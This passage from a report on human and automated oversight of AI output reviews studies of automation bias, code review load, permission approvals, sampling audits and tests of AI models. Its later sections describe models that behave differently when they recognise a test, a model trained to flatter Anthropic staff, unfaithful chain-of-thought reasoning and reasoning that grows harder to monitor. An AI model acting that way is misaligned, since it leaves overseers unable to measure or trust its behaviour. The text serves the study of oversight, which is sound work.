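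On this account, missed errors seem to result more from how organisations arrange the work than from a defect of the human mind. But the maze experiments suit the account unusually well, because the walls were visible and participants could always check the AI's route against the maze. An AI's explanation of a legal conclusion may contain no fault that people can see so directly. The theory also covers only people who decide not to check, but some people check and still miss the error.

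### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers looked for tools among other objects in images resembling airport luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Observers who rarely find anything seem to give up each search sooner and to need stronger evidence before they report a target. Some of the misses may also have been slips of the hand. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most misses in a simple search task disappeared when observers could correct their last answer, though Wolfe's group later showed that the effect persisted in more complex images.

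Demanding stronger evidence is not necessarily irrational. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, her best threshold depends on *p*, the share of outputs that are wrong:

- best threshold: *c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / *d′*

The threshold rises as errors become rarer. The table below applies the formula to a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who reads 1,000 memos.

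| Memos with an error | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share missed | Sound memos rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 421 | 79 | 16% | 79 |
| 200 | 124 | 76 | 38% | 36 |
| 50 | 16 | 34 | 68% | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% | 0 or 1 |

The reviewer's ability to tell wrong memos from sound ones is the same in every row. As the drafting system improves, fewer bad memos reach clients. But she also catches only one error instead of hundreds, and the firm may take this as proof that there was almost nothing to catch.

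A sudden rise in the error rate is more dangerous. Suppose the reviewer has adapted to a system that is wrong 1% of the time, and an update raises the rate to 20%. Until she notices, she will keep missing about 90% of the errors, or 180 in every 1,000 memos. A reviewer who had adapted to the new rate would miss 76.

Her threshold should also depend on the stakes. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm and 5% of the memos are wrong, the rarity of errors and the greater harm of missing one cancel out, so her best threshold is the same as if half of the memos were wrong and both mistakes were equally bad. But people's thresholds seem to drift with what they experience, and a reviewer experiences each needless second look but may never hear about the errors she approved.

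Results on luggage scans may not fully apply to people who check text. A reviewer who routinely looks up every citation has less opportunity to stop early than someone scanning a picture. People may also need more than three examples to learn whether errors are rare or common. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven.

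### Looking without seeing

A supervisor who is required to open the evidence may still not use it. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The software recorded which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some of the people who followed it had skipped readings they needed to check it, but others had opened all the readings that contradicted it.

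Manzey's group suggested two explanations for the second kind of failure. A person may notice the conflict but discount it, perhaps assuming that the aid has information she lacks. Or she may look at the reading without taking it in, as a driver can look towards a cyclist and still pull out in front of him. The two are hard to tell apart because the record of opened readings is the same in both cases.

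People's later accounts of their decisions can also be unreliable. When Mosier's pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember expected warning signs that had never appeared in the simulator.

If the lawyer's firm logs which court decisions she opens, it can prove that she skipped a check, but not that she carried one out. The time she spends is no better evidence. Beck's participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

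### Loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, considers what happens to the operators of a factory or power station when a computer takes over most of their work. Designers automate the parts they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour when almost nothing is happening. Taking over also requires skill, which fades without practice. And since the machine fails in unusual situations, the operator needs more skill than before.

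Bainbridge also observed that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or weighs more factors, the operator cannot follow each step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This is a plausibility judgement, in the sense used for the lawyer's memo.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, provides early evidence that skill may fade quickly. Nineteen experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed colonoscopies, searching the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres then introduced an AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

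The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and other things may have changed between the periods. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for known differences, but unknown ones could still explain it. The study also does not show whether the doctors lost skill, paid less attention without the AI, or would soon have recovered. Even if the decline is real, patients may be better off overall, since in a randomised trial a similar AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% while it was in use. The decline would matter for oversight because someone who finds fewer adenomas unaided is less able to notice the ones the AI misses.

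People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in mathematics practice than students who had never used it, but worse in a later exam taken without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers did not lower exam scores.

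Whether the lost skill matters depends on the check. Osano calls a check *bounded* if it takes far less skill than the work itself, like looking up a citation, and *unbounded* if it takes nearly as much. Suppose an AI models a fish population with a formula that makes the population grow forever, when it should level off. The algebra may be perfect, and a student can recognise the mistake only if she knows enough to have chosen the right model herself. Osano argues that she may need even more knowledge, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

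This argument comes from mathematics teaching, not an experiment, but Beck's results fit it. Participants caught 82% of the errors where the AI got a digit wrong, and about 77% of those where it copied a figure from the wrong year or category. Most participants could not really have found the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules, and they caught only 31% of these, although a summary of the rules was on every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

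A supervisor may also not realise that she lacks the knowledge she needs, in which case she will not ask for help. Osano cites research showing that students' confidence that they have understood technical material is only weakly related to how much they have understood.

### When people resist the machine

Some people trust machines too little. Beck and colleagues cite experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it afterwards, even though it still outperformed humans. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access would probably have done better by following it more often, but the trial did not show whether they rejected its good advice or asked it the wrong questions.

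Attitudes to AI also matter. About 1,200 of Beck's participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The mix of tasks favoured them because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. If a system is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion would produce many more false alarms for each error caught.

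In large trials, doctors with AI support have often done better than doctors without it. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading. It also detected a larger share of all the cancers eventually found (80.5% compared with 73.8%) and cleared healthy women equally often, so it was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

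Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it marks a spot on an image that the doctor can inspect at once, and least when it gives a fluent conclusion that takes nearly as much reasoning to check as to reach. No trial has tested this directly, but the maze results are consistent with it. Sánchez also warns against comparing the evidence for benefit and harm too simply. The trials that show benefits are large, while the studies that show harm are small or weakly designed, but this difference may reflect what researchers set out to measure more than the true balance of benefit and harm.

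Accountability can reduce the bias, but the evidence is mixed. In one of Skitka and Mosier's experiments, students made fewer such errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding professional pilots accountable in a similar way made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, but the experiment could not show whether feeling responsible made them careful or careful pilots were more likely to feel responsible.

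## How should limited human checking be organised?

AI systems now produce work much faster than people can carefully check it, so organisations have to decide which outputs people examine and how. The shortage of human checking is easiest to see in software, where programmers' tools record who reviewed what. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

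### Code review under pressure

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

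The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
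| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of changes tripled, so the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold, if these percentages start from the same months. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment doubled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

Even so, the share of changes that reversed an earlier one (*reverts*) fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that review still worked. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. A security hole or needlessly tangled code can go unnoticed for years. The share also fell even though the number of reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times its earlier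 level, because all changes rose to 1.8 times. Reverts could also stay flat if the code improved while review got worse.

This company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending, so other firms may differ. But review is also limited in open-source software, which anyone can inspect. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 changes that AI agents had written for popular projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the accepted changes that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Someone may have read some of these changes without leaving a record.

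Reviewers do not seem to check code less carefully because an AI wrote it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than changes written by people. Comment counts can mislead, though, because agents wrote 72% of the review comments in Duma's sample. He and colleagues counted only comments by people and found about 9% more on AI-written changes than on other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The number of changes is a more likely cause of thin review.

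### Permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

To test how well people check requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

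The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform poorly. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. But even if ordinary users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of the unsafe commands.

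Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more carefully because they are rarer and cover more. But users may also reject harmless plans because they wanted something different, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they check plans better.

### How many checks it takes to find a fault

When people cannot check everything, they can check a random sample. Let *f* be the share of outputs with a fault, *s* the probability that the checker recognises a fault in front of her, and *n* the number of checks. A single check finds a fault with probability *fs*. All *n* checks find nothing with probability (1 − *fs*)ⁿ, so:

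- probability of finding at least one fault: 1 − (1 − *fs*)ⁿ

The table shows how many checks are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. The last column uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Outputs with a fault | Checker catches all faults | Catches half | Catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 23 | 87 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 440 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,202 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 22,026 |

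For rare faults, the number of checks needed is close to 3 divided by *fs*. If the checker can never recognise a fault, *s* is zero and no number of checks is enough.

By the same formula, if a perfect checker examines 3,000 memos and finds no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of memos have one. If she catches only half of the faults, the firm can be equally confident only that the rate is below 0.2%. A firm that has never measured *s* can conclude very little from a clean record. Any firm also has to restart its count after each update to the system.

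A firm can use random sampling to judge whether its system is good enough to use, but sampling protects very few individual clients. If 1,000 of a million memos contain a fault, a perfect checker who reads 3,000 memos at random will find about three of the faulty ones, leaving about 997 undetected.

Bodkin and colleagues want to use samples to test whether people understand AI-written work. In their *comprehension audits*, independent auditors would pick a piece of research or software and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, the developer would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they could. The auditors would give little notice, so that nobody could cram.

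If a quarter of the teams would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. These numbers assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the chance in the first case would fall to about 90%. Each audit would require a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes and preparation by auditors who know the field. No developer has yet published a trial of the method, so nobody knows how accurately auditors would grade understanding or how much the audits would improve it.

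### Random checks and checks by risk

A firm can find more faults per check by looking where it expects them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 memos contain a fault, and the firm marks 1,000 memos as risky because they concern new laws or large sums. If 60 of the faulty memos are among those marked, checking 300 marked memos at random will find about 18 of them, while checking 300 memos chosen at random from all 10,000 will find about three.

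But if the firm checks only marked memos, it will never find the other 40 faults, or learn that a new kind of error has appeared in work it considers safe. Sending people the cases where an AI has low confidence has the same weakness, because it misses errors the AI makes with high confidence. Random checks can reveal such errors, though slowly. One in 225 of the unmarked memos has a fault, so a perfect checker would need to check about 670 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

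Bodkin and colleagues let auditors choose many cases by importance, novelty or signs that nobody reviewed the work, but recommend selecting some at random. An organisation can use the random cases to track its fault rate over time. The other cases are riskier, so they would exaggerate that rate. The drawback of random checks is that most find nothing wrong.

Evidence from real workplaces is weak. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units for newborn babies. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked all drugs. This gap probably reflects other differences between the units, such as how readily staff reported errors. Units with no second check did not differ significantly from units that checked everything, so selective checking would have to be worse than no checking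 to explain the gap.

### Approval before irreversible actions

A firm can check a sample of an AI agent's finished work if it can still correct the mistakes it finds, for example by recalling an internal memo. It cannot reverse some other actions, such as sending a confidential file to the other side in a lawsuit or deleting the only copy of a database. Sampling would reveal these only after the harm, so somebody has to check them beforehand.

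Prior approval slows the work, and people who receive too many requests may stop reading them. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a week, of which 20 are irreversible. A supervisor who spends 15 seconds on each action needs more than eight hours. If she reviews only the irreversible ones, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. But somebody has to identify those 20 correctly in advance, because any they miss will go ahead without her approval. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even with its automated check.

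A reviewer's refusal must also stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which may record a refusal but still lets the agent go ahead, from an effective gate, which blocks the action. An organisation can find out which it has by refusing a harmless action and seeing whether the agent carries it out anyway.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

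People who see an AI's verdict tend to follow it, so a supervisor might do better if she commits to her own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and two similar ideas. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals.

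Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its reasons at once. Others had to answer first and could then revise their answer, or had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The results for identifying the right ingredient were:

| What people saw | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI suggestion at once | 56% | 8% |
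| AI suggestion after one of the three hurdles | 57% | 27% |

With a hurdle, people did much better on the AI's errors, but still far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that the hurdles made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67% instead of 72%). That loss may be acceptable for a supervisor whose main job is to catch errors. The three hurdles did not differ significantly, so the experiment is not evidence that judging first works better than the other two.

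Participants found the systems with hurdles more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more also did worse when the AI was wrong, so a firm that lets its staff choose the most pleasant design may get the least effective one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, similarly warns that too much disruption can tire people and make their work worse.

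Judging first takes much longer for a hard question than for the choice of an ingredient. The lawyer would have to research her client's question before opening the memo, so the firm would save little by having an AI draft it. If she doesn't do the research, her first judgement may be only a guess, as it was for most of Recchia's participants. The firm could limit the extra work by asking her to judge first on only a sample of memos, which would also give it a record of how often the AI changed her mind for the worse.

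### A second checker

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated aviation task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss problems that the automation failed to report, and to follow its wrong advice when other instruments contradicted it. Crew members who watch the same automation may well miss the same errors.

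Hospitals have far more experience with double-checking, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse checked independently for only 36 (1%). For 92.5%, the check was *primed*, meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose she had worked out.

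Where the hospital required double-checks, they had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where double-checks were optional, the odds of an error were significantly lower, by 29%, when nurses made one. Nurses may check more attentively when they see a reason to, but the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general. Only 36 checks were independent, which is too few to measure their effect.

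Other studies are inconclusive. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) and judged three to be of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American patient safety organisation, agreed that good studies are lacking but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent double-checks selectively.

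Nurses had reasons for checking superficially. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes nurses' primed checks as "performative at best". The wards were short of staff and time, and some nurses thought repeated checks of a familiar drug were pointless. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". At one of the English hospital trusts in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, staff did not agree on what the second signature meant. Under the trust's policy, it was meant to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

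The AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match separately, but this rule could also be reduced to collecting two signatures. A hospital can make the second check independent by giving the second nurse the prescription without the first nurse's calculation, then comparing the two results. The law firm could likewise give the second lawyer the list of citations without saying that a colleague has approved them.

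A second check of a medication dose takes considerable time even when it is superficial. Westbrook's team measured an average of 6.4 minutes per check, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that hospitals require independent checks mainly where the risk is high, and provide enough staff to do them.

### Planted errors

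An organisation can plant errors to measure how many its checkers catch. Anthropic's dangerous commands were planted errors, and so were the hazards in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital exercise in which staff prepared an opioid for a simulated patient. Staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but only 55% noticed that the patient's records listed an allergy, and 63% noticed that a drug had expired. They carried out a median of only one of the seven steps of a proper double-check. These details are more useful than an overall score because they show which checks need to change.

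A test that contains only errors cannot distinguish a good checker from one who rejects everything. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) addresses this with a protocol for testing AI systems on chemistry problems. The tester takes a case she has verified and makes a copy with exactly one fact changed. She gives the system both versions to see whether it notices the fault in the copy and whether it wrongly reports one in the original.

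Lavinda tried the protocol in six conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT identified three of five planted faults when asked for an ordinary evaluation, and the other two after she said that a teaching assistant suspected a problem. In one of those two cases, it identified the wrong unit but kept a wrong conclusion that depended on it. A test should therefore score whether checkers correct errors as well as whether they detect them. The trial was small and included no human checkers, and some of the altered cases differed from the original in more than one respect, so it provides a possible test design but no evidence about how people would perform.

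Under the same design, the law firm would take a memo that an expert has verified, copy it, and replace one real decision in the copy with an invented one. Some lawyers would receive the original and others the copy. No lawyer should receive both close together, because comparing them would reveal the fault.

Planted errors might also make checkers more alert, because errors would be less rare. Signal detection theory predicts that if planting raised the share of wrong memos from 1% to 5%, a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who adjusted her threshold to match would catch about three in ten real errors instead of one in ten, but would also reject more sound memos. Real reviewers may not adjust their thresholds so precisely.

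Planting errors mainly takes time, because an expert has to make realistic ones and checkers have to read them. The firm must also ensure that a planted error never reaches a client, even if every checker misses it. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text on the screen, so approval never caused a dangerous command to run.

### Training, time and authority to refuse

Skitka and colleagues also found that training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report. A warning may prompt people to question the advice they receive, but they still need a routine for finding problems when no advice appears. Training is relatively cheap, but a firm that relies on it alone may continue to miss just as many unreported problems.

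Too little time can make a good check impossible, but more time helps only if checkers have something useful to do with it. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses often skipped double-checks because of interruptions, high workload or the lack of an available second nurse. Reminders, feedback and barcode systems improved compliance in some hospitals, although the studies were few and inconsistent. Compliance is easier to improve than independence. In Westbrook's study, nearly all the nurses made the required check in a primed form rather than independently.

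Checkers also need permission to reject work. Zhao and colleagues note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. In a software company that rewards accepted changes, a reviewer who sends one back lowers her colleague's count and loses time she could have spent raising her own. A firm that wants her to reject bad work must accept missed deadlines and some needless delays. None of these studies varied checkers' authority and compared how many errors they caught, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

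### Measuring whether checkers work

A rejection rate is a poor measure of how well a person checks. Suppose 30 of 1,000 permission requests are dangerous and two supervisors each reject 30 requests, a rate of 3%. One rejects exactly the dangerous requests, while the other clicks at random and stops about one of them.

To tell them apart, an organisation needs each supervisor's catch rate on faulty cases and false alarm rate on sound ones. A random sample of everyday work contains too few faults to measure the catch rate, a problem that planted errors solve. In Jarmak's example, which is meant for automated graders, 2% of outputs are defective. A sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

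Suppose a lawyer reviews 40 memos with a planted error and 40 sound ones, spread over several months. If she objects to 24 of the faulty memos and 4 of the sound ones, her catch rate is 60%, her false alarm rate is 10% and her *d′* is about 1.5. Even with 40 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 45% to 75%. Pooling the results of ten lawyers would give a much more precise estimate for the firm, though not for any one lawyer.

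The firm also has to find out whether the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. It can do this by looking up every citation in a random sample of approved memos. If lawyers catch 90% of planted errors but the approved memos still contain many invented decisions, the planted errors were too easy to notice. When a fault is discovered later, the firm can trace which checks it passed and how long it went unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues attribute this idea to Chan and colleagues, who acknowledge that such figures arrive late.

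If the firm punishes lawyers for low scores, they may put more effort into recognising planted errors than into checking memos. Bodkin and colleagues similarly want to keep comprehension audit results out of performance reviews, so that people can admit what they do not understand. The firm can instead use the scores to set workloads. If lawyers catch most planted errors in their first ten memos of the day but few after the thirtieth, the firm can assign fewer memos a day or give the later ones to someone else.

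## What can be tested in the AI system itself?

A firm may know how well its lawyers catch the AI system's errors but still know little about the system itself. A sample of past memos does not show why the system invents decisions, or what it would write about a case unlike any in the sample. To find out, somebody has to examine the system by testing its behaviour, looking for contradictions between its answers, reading the reasoning it writes down, or measuring its internal activity.

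The tests an inspector can run depend on her access to the model. With *black-box access*, she can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, she can also see its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity or its training data.

### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test measures what a model does in a chosen situation. The examiner writes prompts, collects answers and counts how often a behaviour occurs. If she changes one detail and repeats the test, she can find out what causes the behaviour.

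*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this procedure. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a piece of code with a function that produced random whole numbers from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggest a range, but they did not work as one. After the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. Each such investigation cost about $1 to $2 and required only black-box access.

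The law firm could similarly delete a client's remark that she hopes the supplier is liable and see whether the memo's conclusion changes. If it does, the conclusion depended on the client's hopes as well as the contract.

Behavioural tests can mislead because they cover only the situations that testers think to try. Researchers have trained a model to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. An examiner who never mentioned Anthropic would miss this behaviour.

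A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental OpenAI training run. Let *m* be the rate at which a model misbehaves in real use, and *a* the share of tests it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, and recognition is unrelated to everything else, then:

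- measured rate of misbehaviour: (1 − *a*)*m*

If *m* is 5%, a system that recognises 20.6% of the tests lowers its measured rate only to about 4%, while one that recognises 95% lowers it to 0.25%. These figures assume that recognition is random, which is unlikely. Tests that offer an obvious opportunity for sabotage may be both the easiest to recognise and the most important.

### Consistency checks

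A behavioural test needs a standard for judging each answer. When nobody knows the right answer, an examiner can still check whether several answers are consistent with each other. Suppose the drafting system gives the client a 60% chance of winning her lawsuit and, in a separate conversation, gives the other side a 60% chance of winning the same suit. The two chances add up to 120%, so at least one forecast must be wrong.

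Let *a* be the forecast for an event and *b* the forecast for its opposite. The correct probabilities add up to 1, so the two errors together must be at least as large as the gap between *a* + *b* and 1. Therefore:

- the worse forecast is wrong by at least |*a* + *b* − 1| / 2

Here the worse forecast is off by at least 10 percentage points. The contradiction does not show which forecast to distrust, as with the two court transcripts in *Arbuckle v. Tanner*.

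Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). If a position has no pawns and no possibility of castling, rotating the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In the latter cases, about 180 in all, even an amateur could see that at least one of the two ratings was badly wrong. Searching deliberately for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

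They also tested forecasts by two language models that are now several generations old. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in other words must get the same answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only rise or only fall, such as the record time for 100 metres | 42.0% | 16.0% |
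| Conditional probabilities must obey Bayes' rule: P(A given B) · P(B) = P(B given A) · P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

In a third task, GPT-3.5 decided whether defendants should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it refused a defendant bail but granted it when the researchers made the same defendant's criminal record worse.

A supervisor can treat a contradiction as proof of an error, provided the questions really are equivalent. Passing the checks proves much less, because a forecaster that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself when a question is reversed or paraphrased. A model that makes the same mistake every time also passes.

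*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasting systems on questions whose outcomes were already known, to test whether more consistent systems were also more accurate. On one set of questions, inconsistencies in conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with inaccurate forecasts. Contradictions between forecasts for an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 with inaccuracy on that set but −0.36 on another, so a supervisor can't assume that every check is informative. Some of the correlation may exist because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

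They then corrected a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used to correct them, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar problem when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Serious contradictions between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A developer who trains a model to pass a few consistency checks may therefore make those checks useless as evidence of the model's accuracy.

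### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A supervisor, or a program she uses, can search these steps for signs of trouble. If the drafting system wrote that it had found no supporting decision and would make one up, she would not need to check a database to know that the decision was invented. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that such monitoring has helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour in its models.

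The written steps can leave out what determined the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B because of the hint but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning is *unfaithful*. Karvonen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, as well as many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though an explicit plan to invent a citation is still a good reason to investigate.

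Monitoring a model's reasoning could also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI published a finding, quoted by Gizmodo, that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Several safety experts worry that other companies will go further and build models whose reasoning steps people cannot read at all, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026).

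### Measuring internal activity

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, its *activations*, from which it computes its answer. *Interpretability* research tries to work out what happens inside a model, partly by finding out what these numbers represent. A supervisor needs a tool to translate them:

- A *linear probe* is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that turns activations into a score, for instance for how likely the model is to be deceptive.
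- A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into many components, called *features*. People or programs then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.
- An *activation oracle* is a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations.
- A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary English.

These tools can provide evidence about things the model never writes down. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used interpretability to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. But nobody knows whether the models actually had such awareness, so it is hard to know how far to trust the results.

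The way researchers train a natural language autoencoder shows why a fluent reading can be wrong. One part turns an activation *h* into a description, and another part tries to reconstruct *h* from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The usual score is the share of the variation between activations that the reconstructions capture, where *h̄* is the average activation:

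- fraction of variance explained: 1 − Σ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / Σ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

A false statement in the description can raise this score if it helps the second part tell one activation from another. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested these tools on auditing tasks, such as discovering whether a hint had misled a model. Performance improved on every task early in training, but longer training could make it worse on some.

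Other evidence can support a reading. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how researchers checked a reading of evaluation awareness. They compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and altered the model's activations to increase or reduce awareness. The reading changed as expected each time. These results show that something inside the model tracks the difference between a test and real use, but not that it caused a particular behaviour.

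### The auditing game of 2025

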